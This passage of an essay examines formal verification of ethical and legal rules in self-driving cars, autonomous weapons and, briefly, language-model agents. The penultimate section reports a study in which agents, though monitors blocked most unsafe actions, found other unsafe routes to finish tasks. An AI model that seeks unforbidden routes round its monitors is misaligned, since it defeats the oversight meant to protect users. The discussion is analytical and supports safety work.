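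The first version of the third rule forbade a car to proceed unless all the others had given way. If a car is skidding and cannot help proceeding, the rule can be satisfied only if the others give way, so under the logic, the skidding car has a duty to make them do so. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore replaced this version with a rule that a car without the right of way does not proceed. But the same argument seems to apply to the new version, since a skidding car bound by it ought to make sure that it has the right of way.

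Their objection about other people's crashes uses the logic's theorem that refraining from refraining from something is the same as doing it. They read RSS as allowing a car not to refrain from provoking a crash between others, and conclude that it allows the car to provoke one. This conclusion depends more on their reading of RSS than on the theorem, and RSS does not address such crashes or expressly permit them. The example of needless braking is enough to show that a car could be proved to comply with RSS and still endanger the traffic behind it.

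Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also built a model checker and ran it on a small model of a published controller that joins and leaves a motorway. The checker works out whether the controller has an obligation, given the numerical values attached to its actions, but not whether the car will fulfil it. The controller had no obligation to avoid a collision, even at the next step, except after it had given up on joining the motorway. In the model, another driver could always hit the car, so no action guaranteed its safety.

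They then changed the model so that a crash happened only if the car refused to yield and another driver was aggressive. When yielding had a high value, the merging car did have an obligation to avoid a collision at the next step. When refusing to yield was among its best actions, the car lost this obligation and gained permission to drive both assertively, which RSS is meant to allow, and aggressively, which RSS is meant to rule out. Under the values they tried in this model, the car always had either both permissions or neither.

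### Writing traffic law as formulas

RSS is a proposal by engineers, but a car must also obey the traffic law of the country it is in. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys attempts to write this law in temporal logic.

The German rule on following distance is a good example. As a rule, a driver must leave a gap large enough to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly. In temporal logic, this becomes roughly

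$$\text{always}\,\big((\text{ahead in lane} \wedge \neg\,\text{just cut in}) \rightarrow \text{gap} \ge d_{\text{safe}}\big)$$

for every other vehicle. The part about cutting in is an exception, without which you would break the rule whenever somebody squeezed into the gap in front of you. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, use a formula of this kind and count a vehicle as having just cut in for two seconds.

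The formula still needs a value for $d_{\text{safe}}$, which the regulation does not give. Manas and colleagues describe how Sebastian Maierhofer and colleagues worked with legal experts to find one, drawing on court decisions and on a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. At 108 km/h this comes to 54 metres, below the 69.9 metres of the RSS example. At 60 km/h it comes to 30 metres, while RSS with the same values requires only 25. Both are defensible readings of the law, and which one is stricter depends on the speed. A judge can therefore conclude little from a proof that a car keeps a sufficient distance without knowing which reading the proof used.

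Once the formula is fixed, software can check a recorded or planned journey against it. In *signal temporal logic*, the result is a number that shows by how much the car kept or broke the rule. Albert Rizaldi and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to verify the checking software, so that it would not miss a violation because of a bug.

Vague words are harder to deal with when there is no rule of thumb. One method is to take the threshold from what human drivers do. Manas and colleagues cite a project that analysed hundreds of lane changes to find out how far a car can drift sideways before it interferes with neighbouring vehicles. They compare this to the way courts judge reasonableness, but the comparison holds only up to a point, because common behaviour can be careless. If most drivers on a road follow too closely, a minimum distance learned from them will be too short. Speed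 limits raise the opposite problem, since the number is exact but the police often tolerate a little more. One group of researchers built in a tolerance of 5 per cent, which matches how the police enforce the limit but not what the law requires.

Exceptions can bring the vagueness back. Manas and Adrian Paschke arrange each rule as a base with layers of exceptions. The base might forbid crossing a solid line, and an exception might allow it to pass a broken-down vehicle, "if done with caution". The system can then record that the car crossed the line lawfully, which would help an investigator. But somebody still has to define caution. Most projects also cover only part of the traffic code, such as motorway driving.

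### Can a language model read the rules?

Translating a whole traffic code by hand would take years, and the code would change in the meantime, so some researchers want to use language models to process the text of the law directly. Manas and colleagues describe a system by Tianhui Cai and colleagues in which one component retrieves the regulations that apply to the scene and a language model interprets them for the planner. When the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, the model infers that the car must stop and gives the reason in plain English. The same car could drive in another country if it were given that country's regulations.

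Manas and colleagues warn that such a model may add rules that are not in the text, get exceptions wrong or give different results for the same text on different occasions. They consider it safer for legal experts to write each rule in a restricted form of English, which ordinary software converts into logic the same way every time. Experts still have to do most of the work, but they can read the rules they approve.

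*SanDRA* (2025), by Yuanfei Lin, Sebastian Illing and Matthias Althoff, uses a language model to propose driving decisions and then checks them. The model receives a description of the traffic and ranks actions such as braking or changing lanes. Other software turns each action into a temporal logic formula, adds the traffic rules, and calculates every position the car could reach while satisfying both. It discards any action that leaves the car no safe path. In simulations, including some with dense traffic, the system produced actions that were provably safe and, where possible, legal.

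This is a better use of a language model. If the model proposes something foolish, the check rejects it, so the passengers may be delayed but should stay safe. The proof depends on the formulas for the traffic rules, which people still have to write and check, and on the predictions of what other drivers might do, but not on the model's interpretation of the situation.

### Choosing which rule to break

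Sometimes a car cannot obey every rule. If a broken-down lorry blocks its lane, the car has to cross a solid line or wait behind the lorry indefinitely. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how nuTonomy handled such conflicts in its self-driving cars.

A *rule* in their sense is a function $r$ that gives each possible outcome a score for how badly it breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. For a speed limit, the score could be the time spent above it. For harm to people, they suggest the kinetic energy that the car transfers to human bodies, so that it slows down as much as it can even if it cannot avoid hitting someone. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with priorities between them. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, whenever $x$ breaks some rule more badly, it breaks a more important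 rule less badly:

$$r(x) > r(y)\ \Rightarrow\ \exists\, r' \text{ above } r:\ r'(x) < r'(y)$$

A rulebook resembles the priority lists of Drechsler and Plump, but their program counts violated properties, while a rulebook also measures how serious each violation is. It may also leave two rules unranked. If nobody has decided whether staying in lane matters more than keeping well clear of a parked car, the manufacturer can choose.

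Censi and colleagues prove that a manufacturer can rank two unranked rules, combine rules of equal rank into one score, or add a new rule at the bottom without reversing any of the rulebook's existing preferences. A regulator could therefore publish a short national rulebook and let companies fill in the rest. The researchers want the priorities for safety and liability set this way because they do not think engineers should decide them. Their software used about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against frightening farm animals.

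One of their experiments shows how the ranking of collisions changes what the car does. A simulated car is travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car needs almost 13 metres to stop, so it will hit one of them. If all collisions count equally, it swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to brake and the impact is gentler. If collisions for which it would be at fault rank above other collisions, it stays in its lane and has a harder crash with the vehicle driving on the wrong side of the road. A manufacturer might prefer the crash in which its car is not at fault, but the people in the colliding vehicles probably would not.

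Planners that use such rankings have become much faster. The one by Halder and colleagues ranks 12 rules, with the car's physical limits and collisions at the top, making way for ambulances just below, and keeping to the timetable at the bottom. It divides the violation of each rule into levels and writes these as binary digits, with the most important rule first. Suppose there are three rules, about collisions, progress and staying in lane. A plan that involves a collision, makes poor progress (level 4) and stays in lane becomes 1, 100, 00, which is 48 in decimal. A plan without a collision starts with 0 and can reach at most 31, so its number is always lower than that of a plan with one. The planner then only has to find the plan with the smallest number.

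In 1,750 simulated scenarios, this method took an average of 0.38 seconds per plan. The usual method, which handles rules one at a time from the top down, took 4.9 seconds and found no plan in 51.3 per cent of the scenarios. At a busy junction, the simulated car moved aside for an ambulance, returned to its lane, and braked hard when an impatient driver cut in.

The planner has limits as a basis for proof. It tries only a finite sample of possible movements, so it may miss the best one. It also treats two violations on the same level as equal, so a less important rule can determine the choice between them. In the simulation the car made a new plan every 0.2 seconds, so even 0.38 seconds per plan is too slow for real-time use. Halder and colleagues have not yet tested the planner on a road.

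### When someone will be hurt whatever the car does

German law includes a ranking of its own. In 2021 the German parliament added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act, which sets technical requirements for cars that drive themselves without a human driver. As enacted, it requires an accident-avoidance system that

- is designed to avoid and reduce harm;
- takes account of the importance of the different legal interests at stake if it cannot avoid harming one of them, with the protection of human life as the highest priority;
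- does not weigh people further by personal characteristics if it cannot avoid endangering human life one way or another.

The priority for human life has the same form as a rulebook, with harm to life at the top and everything else below. A verifier could check it in a model that specifies the outcome of each manoeuvre. Some existing designs would fail this check. A car that ranks avoiding fault above everything else will endanger a person who caused the situation rather than damage a parked car and be at fault. With the settings Halder and colleagues used, their planner records only whether a collision occurs. Hitting a pedestrian would therefore count the same as hitting a parked van, and a lower rule, perhaps the one about the timetable, would decide between them. They mention that a designer can distinguish more levels of collision, and a designer in Germany would have to do so.

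How the priority applies to small risks is less clear. In practice, a car can only estimate the probability of harm. Suppose it can either wreck a parked car for certain or swerve past it with a one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody. Under a strict ranking, it would have to wreck the parked car, however small the chance of a death. The designer may want a threshold below which a risk no longer counts, but the Act does not set one.

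The ban on weighing people by their personal characteristics can also be written as a formula: the car must choose the same manoeuvre whatever the personal characteristics of the people in the scene. This is individual fairness applied to steering instead of loans. As with loans, a planner that never receives anyone's age or sex can still rely on proxies. For example, one suggestion is to minimise the kinetic energy that the car transfers to human bodies. At the same speed, a car transfers less energy to a lighter body, so a planner that estimated people's weight would steer towards a child in preference to an adult, even without any information about age. Using one standard weight for everybody would remove this problem, and a verifier could confirm that. A cyclist's helmet is a harder case, because a car that tried to minimise deaths might choose to hit the cyclist who wears one, and the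 Act does not settle whether a helmet is a personal characteristic.

It also doesn't settle whether a car should take into account the number of people at risk. An ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry recommended the ban on using personal characteristics in 2017. The commission also rejected offsetting victims against one another, yet thought that programming cars to reduce the number of people injured might be justifiable. The duty to reduce harm suggests that a car should endanger one person to spare five, but a 2006 ruling by the Federal Constitutional Court points the other way. The court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent passengers on board, even to save people on the ground. If one manufacturer programmed its cars to swerve towards the one person and another programmed them to stay in lane and hit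 the five, a verifier could prove that both programs satisfy the two formulas.

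## Can a weapon be proved to respect the law of war?

A proof about a car can start from the rule that it should not hit people. A weapon exists to do harm, so its rules concern whom it may attack and how much other damage an attack may do. Most of these rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and three duties in it matter most here:

- *Distinction*: attack only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects.
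- *Proportionality*: do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated.
- *Precautions*: do everything feasible to check the target and limit harm to civilians, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

All three duties restrict attacks and none requires one, so a weapon that never fired would comply with all of them. A designer can therefore make compliance easier to prove by having the weapon hold fire more often, but a weapon that holds fire too often would not sell.

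### Writing the duties as properties

For distinction, the obvious formula is

$$\text{always}\,(\text{attack}(x) \rightarrow \text{lawful target}(x))$$

As with the rule about taxiing, a proof can cover only the program's own record of $x$. The Protocol adds that in case of doubt a person counts as a civilian. A designer could express this with a threshold $\tau$, so that the weapon attacks only if its estimate $p(x)$ of the probability that $x$ is a lawful target is high enough:

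$$\text{always}\,(\text{attack}(x) \rightarrow p(x) \ge \tau)$$

The estimate can be badly wrong even if the software recognises people well. Suppose it correctly labels 99 per cent of fighters and 99 per cent of civilians. In a place where half of 10,000 people are fighters, it labels 4,950 fighters and 50 civilians as fighters, so about 1 per cent of those it would attack are civilians. In a town with 100 fighters among 10,000 people, it labels 99 fighters and 99 civilians as fighters, so half of those it would attack are civilians. A weapon that kept using its estimates from the first place would still satisfy the formula in the town.

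Proportionality compares two unlike things. Let $H(a)$ be the civilian harm expected from attack $a$, and $M(a)$ the military advantage. The treaty gives no unit for either and no rate of exchange between them. A verifier can still check that the program is consistent. If it refuses one attack as disproportionate, it should refuse any other that would do at least as much harm for no more advantage:

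$$\text{refuse}(a) \wedge H(b) \ge H(a) \wedge M(b) \le M(a)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{refuse}(b)$$

A program that tolerated far too many civilian deaths could pass this test, provided it did so consistently.

Parts of the duty of precaution are easier to formalize. The Protocol requires attackers who can choose between objectives of similar military value to pick the one that endangers civilians least, which is a comparison like the uncrewed aircraft's choice of landing site. The duty to call off an attack can be written as a temporal formula requiring that whenever the program has recorded that the target is protected and can still stop the attack, it does so at the next step. The duty to do everything "feasible" to check the target is harder to formalize, because what is feasible depends on the time available, the equipment and the danger to the attacker's own side.

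### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, which he and his colleagues at Georgia Tech described in 2009, is the best-known attempt to build these duties into a machine. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. It holds a set $F$ of prohibitions, which come from the law of war and from the *rules of engagement*, a force's own orders about when its members may use force. It also holds a set $O$ of obligations, which come only from the rules of engagement. One of these is that the machine must engage enemy convoys. If the machine has identified the target with enough certainty, a proposed attack $a$ goes forward only if

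$$\big(\exists\, o \in O:\ o(a)\big)\ \wedge\ \big(\forall f \in F:\ \neg f(a)\big)$$

The governor permits an attack only if at least one obligation applies and no prohibition does. It therefore blocks an attack that breaks no rule if no order requires it. When it blocks an attack, it reports the reason to the operator and the planning software. Two people must agree before anyone can change a prohibition that comes from the law of war.

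Like the rules of the air, these prohibitions were translated from English into formulas. The English text of one forbids attacks on cultural property, but its formula forbids attacks on any target *near* a cultural landmark. The formula is more cautious, but a lawyer who approved only the English text would not have known that.

An attack that passes these checks then undergoes a proportionality calculation. The governor looks for the way to carry it out that causes the least damage and fewest casualties, and consults a table. The table grades the military necessity of the target from 1 to 5 and the expected collateral damage as none, low, medium or high. Level 1 permits no collateral damage, level 2 low, levels 3 and 4 medium, and level 5 high. Arkin and his colleagues describe these values as purely hypothetical. The table passes the consistency test above, but it sets no limit at level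 5, whereas the law forbids excessive harm to civilians however important the target is.

The team demonstrated the governor on a simulated uncrewed aircraft whose main software tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral. The governor classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the attack. In the other, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a way to attack the convoy that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The necessity level was 2, so their deaths had to count as "low" damage.

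Both simulated missions went as the designers intended, but the simulation supplied the labels. Arkin's team presents accurate identification as a major assumption of the research. The constraints are simple statements joined by "and", so a model checker could probably prove that the veto works for every combination of labels. *Ethical Robots*, a news report on the project in Communications of the ACM, said it was unclear when, if ever, the US Defense Department would use the system.

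### Would it behave better than a soldier?

Arkin did not expect such machines to be perfect, but lecture slides from Tufts University quote his 2009 view that they "can perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of". His main reason is that a machine does not need to defend itself. A frightened soldier may shoot at an approaching figure who is unarmed, while a machine can hold its fire until the threat is confirmed, even if the enemy destroys it in the meantime. A machine also does not act out of anger or a desire to avenge dead friends. Arkin drew on a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which about one in ten soldiers and marines reported mistreating non-combatants by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging their property.

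The survey is good evidence that soldiers break the rules, but it contains no figure for machines. The governor would prevent deliberate cruelty, since no order requires it, but it would not prevent the weapon from misidentifying people. A fault in the recognition software would be present in every copy of the weapon. Supporting Arkin's comparison would require measuring how often soldiers and machines attack the wrong people in similar conditions.

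### What the sensors do not report

The roboticist Noel Sharkey has argued that the main difficulty is assigning the labels. The Protocol defines civilians as people who do not belong to the armed forces, and they lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A farmer with a rifle and a fighter with a rifle may look the same on camera. Whether someone counts as a civilian depends on what they are doing and why, and people often work this out from local knowledge that no sensor provides.

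Fighters also become protected from attack the moment they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the Geneva Conventions, finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of violations. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) includes wounded and surrendering fighters, as well as civilians, among those at risk.

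Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem, choosing the means of attack that does the least collateral damage, and a hard one, deciding whether the advantage justifies the remaining damage at all. Arkin's search deals with the easy problem. For the hard one, he relies on a table of numbers that somebody made up in advance. Nallur concludes that no known ethical governor could infer whether a response is proportional.

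The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that lives and military advantage have no common scale, and that under the law of war a human being is expected to deliberate about them. On this view, a machine that always reached the same answers as a good commander would still be unacceptable, because no human would have made the judgement. *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* (Davey, 2016) reports Asaro's proposal to prohibit automated decisions about lethal force.

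Human commanders have no formula for weighing military advantage against civilian injury either. Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available, and they accept that reasonable people differ. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the international war crimes prosecutor thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably weigh the two differently. It would be odd to reject a machine merely because it lacks a formula too.

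The objection is stronger when it concerns timing. The military value of a bridge depends on whether an army is about to cross it, and the person who filled in the table months earlier could not have known that. A commander can take it into account on the day and explain the decision afterwards. This is a serious objection to a weapon that assigns values to targets itself over a long mission, but a much weaker one if a commander has assessed one particular attack and the weapon carries it out within the hour.

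### Narrowing the task

Defenders of autonomous weapons often reply that the hard judgements do not arise everywhere. The military lawyer Michael Schmitt gives the examples of tanks in a remote desert and warships far from shipping routes. If no civilians are present, the expected harm to them is zero, so no attack can be disproportionate.

The ICRC, which wants much stricter rules, would also narrow the range of targets, limiting autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects are military objectives only because of their use, purpose or location, which can change. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to carrying passengers. A weapon that received its target list in the morning might destroy the bus in the afternoon, when it is a civilian object again, but a tank's status is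 unlikely to change in that time.

Restricting target types mainly helps with distinction. It does much less for proportionality, since a tank can stand next to a school. A narrow weapon therefore also needs limits on area and time, which let a commander judge whether civilians are likely to be present at one place during one short period.

A verifier can prove that a program observes limits of this kind:

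$$\text{always}\,\big(\text{attack} \rightarrow (\text{in area} \wedge \text{in time} \wedge \text{class on list} \wedge \neg\,\text{abort received})\big)$$

Checks this simple also avoid the undecidable cases described by Englert and colleagues. Each still relies on an assumption. The area limit requires accurate navigation, the time limit requires a working clock, and the limit on target classes requires correct recognition. Recognizing a warship is easier than recognizing a person, but it still has an error rate, which an enemy will try to raise.

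The proof about aborting covers only commands that arrive. If the enemy jams the radio, the weapon can continue an attack its operator has tried to abort and still satisfy the formula. A designer can instead require the weapon to attack only while it keeps receiving permission, so that jamming prevents the attack rather than the abort. Some armed forces will dislike this, because one attraction of autonomy is that the weapon keeps working when communications fail.

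Suppose a commander judges that an area will be empty of civilians for the next hour. If the proof's assumptions hold, the commander can rely on the program to keep to that area and that hour. If a family drives in after twenty minutes, the proof still holds, but the commander's forecast was wrong. Whether the weapon notices the family again depends on its ability to recognize civilians.

### How states check new weapons

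Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review and need not publish the result. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules.

Reviewers of a rifle can examine the weapon itself and leave distinction and proportionality to the soldier who fires it. An autonomous weapon performs part of the soldier's task, so reviewers also have to know how well its software does this, and where. A proof could help them, particularly if they turned its assumptions into conditions of use. For instance, if the proof assumes that only the enemy is in the area, the approval could exclude towns. Reviewers would need to review the weapon again whenever its software changed,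 or if it went on learning after approval.

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the situation, so no verifier could check this requirement until someone decided what it means for a given weapon. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, but weapons must complete their attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask the operator. These requirements are close to the formula above, so a contractor could offer a proof that a weapon meets them. The directive also calls for rigorous verification, validation and realistic testing. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although some defensive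 systems under human supervision are exempt and officials can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

In 2024 DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. The programme, which does not build weapons, uses many computer-generated variations on a scenario for this work. Such benchmarks could test a system's recognition and judgement, which are assumed to be sound in formal proofs.

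A benchmark also needs an answer key. Nearly everybody would agree on the answer for a hospital with no fighters nearby, but for the taxi beside the convoy, the people writing the key would have to settle the proportionality question themselves. A high score would then show that the machine's answers matched theirs. A good average can also hide rare disasters, so it would be sensible to report the worst failures separately.

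### The UN negotiations

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023, the parties asked a group of government experts for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The group met for thirty days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

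According to the chair's summary, in an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the elements define a lethal autonomous weapon system, confirm that the law of war applies, require control and human judgement, and list measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life. In the same transcript, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes to the text, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had gone. Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and, in an argument similar to Arkin's, expected autonomous weapons to bring large humanitarian advantages. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate stated that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard.

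Even the definition makes such a weapon hard to verify or review. The draft in CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. The final version covers components "operating together" that can find and attack a target without human intervention. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari points out that in a network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it, and the roles may change with the circumstances. It may be impossible to tell in advance which combination will make up the weapon. Read literally, the definition might even bring a sensor under Article 36 because it *could* feed such an attack. A formal model needs a fixed list of components, and a proof about one combination does not cover another.

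The ICRC had asked the group in August to restore the restriction to military objectives by nature, which had appeared in earlier drafts. It also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. These proposals are among the most useful in the talks for verification, because they give a reviewer much more to check than "control and human judgement" does. A reviewer can read a target list to see whether it contains people or buses, then ask for a proof that the program attacks nothing outside the list.

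By the autumn, the dispute had moved to what the experts should do next. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that seven countries wanted twenty-five days of negotiations and a draft treaty text in 2027, while Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru suggested fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted at the UN for a resolution on the subject.

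The CCW works by consensus, so that majority was not enough. The Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, because the United States, Russia and other military powers opposed one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the parties instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. They will decide only afterwards whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. For now, each state chooses the specification for its own weapons, and Russia's delegate said in September that the forms and methods of human control should remain a matter for states.

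## What does a proof leave out when the system is in use?

Long before programs had ethical rules, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) predicted in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that program verification was "bound to fail". They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read, retell, generalise and use the proof, and find mistakes as they do so. In their view, nobody would do this for a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program.

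They also had two logical objections. The first is that people state requirements informally while a program is formal, so the step from one to the other is informal and no proof covers it. The second is that a proof that a program matches its specification is worth little unless people wrote the two independently, and in practice engineers revise each in light of the other.

Automatic verifiers have passed real systems, which De Millo and colleagues expected would never happen. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) cites CompCert, a realistic C compiler that took about three person-years to verify, and the seL4 kernel, which by its estimate took about 20. Nobody has to read such proofs line by line, because a computer checks them. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the checker is a small program that rejects any invalid proof. People still have to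 read the specification, which is the statement that the proof establishes, so the social process that De Millo and colleagues described is now most useful there.

Leslie Lamport, who answered them in a *Letter to the Editor*, credits them with some excellent observations. But he thinks they contrast sensible engineering with a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held.

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in his 1988 article "Program Verification: The Very Idea". People can prove things about an algorithm from axioms because it is a mathematical object, but a program running on a chip is a physical process, and only experience can show whether the chip behaves as the axioms describe. No proof can therefore guarantee what a running program will do, including whether it will cause harm.

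Several verification researchers replied angrily to Fetzer that they had never claimed otherwise. All engineers calculate with models. A stress calculation for a bridge leaves out rust, but a builder who skipped the calculation would build worse bridges. Fetzer was right about what a proof covers, but proofs are still useful. A proof rules out whole classes of failure if the chip behaves as modelled, and long experience with chips gives good reason to expect that it will. Sensors, roads and people depart from their models much more often than chips do.

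### Gaps between the proof and the machine

A system proven to reason correctly can still act on wrong facts. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and whenever the classification changed, it ignored her earlier movements when predicting where she would go. Nobody had claimed a proof for this car, but a proof that it braked whenever it predicted that something would enter its path would not have helped her, because for most of those seconds it did not predict that she would.

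The investigators also found that the designers had not planned for pedestrians who cross the road outside a crosswalk. A proof cannot reveal this kind of omission from the specification. Such omissions also occur in much simpler software. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on a verified program for zlib, a common format for compressed data. One of the two bugs it reports let an attacker disable the program, which the specification did not rule out.

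Some guarantees depend on what other people do. The RSS guarantee, for example, depends on how hard the car in front brakes. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. This keeps the aircraft apart if both crews obey. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, the system gave both crews suitable instructions, but an air traffic controller told the crew that should have climbed to descend. They followed the controller, both aircraft descended, and 71 people died in the collision.

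A system may also meet inputs that its designers never modelled. In June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. Its navigation software came from the Ariane 4. The engineers had reasoned that a number related to horizontal speed would always fit in the space reserved for it, so they left out the safeguard against overflow. This was true of the Ariane 4, but the Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster. The number overflowed, and the main and backup units both shut down because they ran the same software. De Millo and colleagues had warned of a "Titanic effect", in which people who believe a failure is impossible remove the protection against it, which makes the failure worse when it happens.

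Software updates are a more routine problem. De Millo and colleagues saw no reason to think a proof would carry over to a program that differed by a single line. In 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars because a software update could make them brake suddenly for no reason. A designer can repeat the verification after each update, which would take less than half a minute per formula for the uncrewed aircraft described earlier. Repeating it for a neural network is harder, because retraining can change every weight and the verifier has to start again.

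Finally, the tools may contain errors. The other zlib bug was a buffer overflow, in which data is written past the memory set aside for it. It was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software on which every compiled Lean program depends, and the proof relied on this software being correct. The verified code itself produced no memory errors in 105 million test runs. This is good evidence for verification, but the runtime bug shows the limits of what the proof covered.

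### The safety case

Engineers deal with these gaps by making the proof one part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and environment. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) works through an example about a self-driving car and pedestrians.

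They begin with a limit on how often the car may hit someone. An impact at less than 10 km/h may happen once in 100,000 hours of driving on average, and an impact at more than 40 km/h once in a billion hours. They assume that on urban roads at 50 km/h, a pedestrian gets in the car's way about once in 1,000 hours. The share of these encounters that may end in a gentle impact is therefore

$$\frac{1{,}000}{100{,}000} = 0.01$$

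A proof deals in certainties and not in rates, so they set the probability aside for the moment. They ask for a proof that the car never hits a pedestrian if its sensing, planning and braking all work as specified and the surroundings are as assumed. They then bring the probability back as a limit on how often the three components may depart from their specifications:

$$P(\text{sensing fails}) + P(\text{planning fails}) + P(\text{braking fails}) \le 0.01$$

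The sum is a safe upper limit even if the failures are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

The table shows what the proof takes for granted and what evidence the engineers would still have to collect.

| Part | What the proof takes for granted | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The error in a pedestrian's position stays within a set limit | Mostly checks on recorded data |
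| Planning | The software requests full braking whenever its safety condition fails | Mostly checks of outputs against inputs |
| Braking | The car follows the requested acceleration to within a set margin | Tests that include the car's response |
| Surroundings | Pedestrians stay within a set range of speeds | None supplied; left as an assumption |

The proof replaces the reviews and tests that would otherwise have to show that the three component specifications together make the car safe. This saves a lot of work, because faults of this kind are hard to find by driving. For example, a car may drive too fast to stop for somebody at the roadside, but the mistake has no effect unless that person steps out. Separating the components also keeps test data useful for longer. Engineers can keep using the same recordings to check the sensors after they change the planner, whereas any change may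 make a test of the complete car out of date.

Rare events are still a problem in this example. The proof rules out every impact while its conditions hold, but it doesn't show how fast the car will be going if one of them fails. By the same calculation as before, no more than one encounter in a million can be allowed to end in an impact at more than 40 km/h. Unless the engineers have other evidence that failures lead only to slower impacts, the three components together must fail in no more than one encounter in a million. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone would take about three million encounters without a failure. Engineers can stage encounters or reuse recordings, but they then have to argue that these resemble what the car will meet in traffic.

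Krook and colleagues acknowledge that somebody must still validate the assumption about pedestrians for the roads where the car will drive. Their simple, illustrative model allows a pedestrian's sideways speed to be anything from zero up to a maximum, but never negative. Read literally, this excludes a person who turns back halfway across the road. The same mistake in a model used for a real car would not invalidate the proof. But because the assumption is written as a formula, a reviewer who knows how people cross roads has a chance of spotting the mistake.

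### Certificates for language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out tasks by calling software tools, for example to change a booking or transfer money. Its surroundings and the things it must not do are harder to describe than those of a vehicle on a road. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce rules for such agents, and identified specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated plain English into a formal planning language, and only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the translations had the right meaning. Many more were grammatical, so a verifier would accept them and might certify the wrong property.

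Enforcing a rule one action at a time also leaves gaps. In one study, monitors blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This result comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very weak. The result is still plausible, because an agent that is trying to finish a task will keep looking for actions that the rules do not forbid. Anyone who issues a certificate for an agent should therefore list what the specification covers and state that the certificate depends on the specification being complete, so that buyers do not assume an agent that breaks no listed rule can do no harm.

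### Proofs have become cheaper

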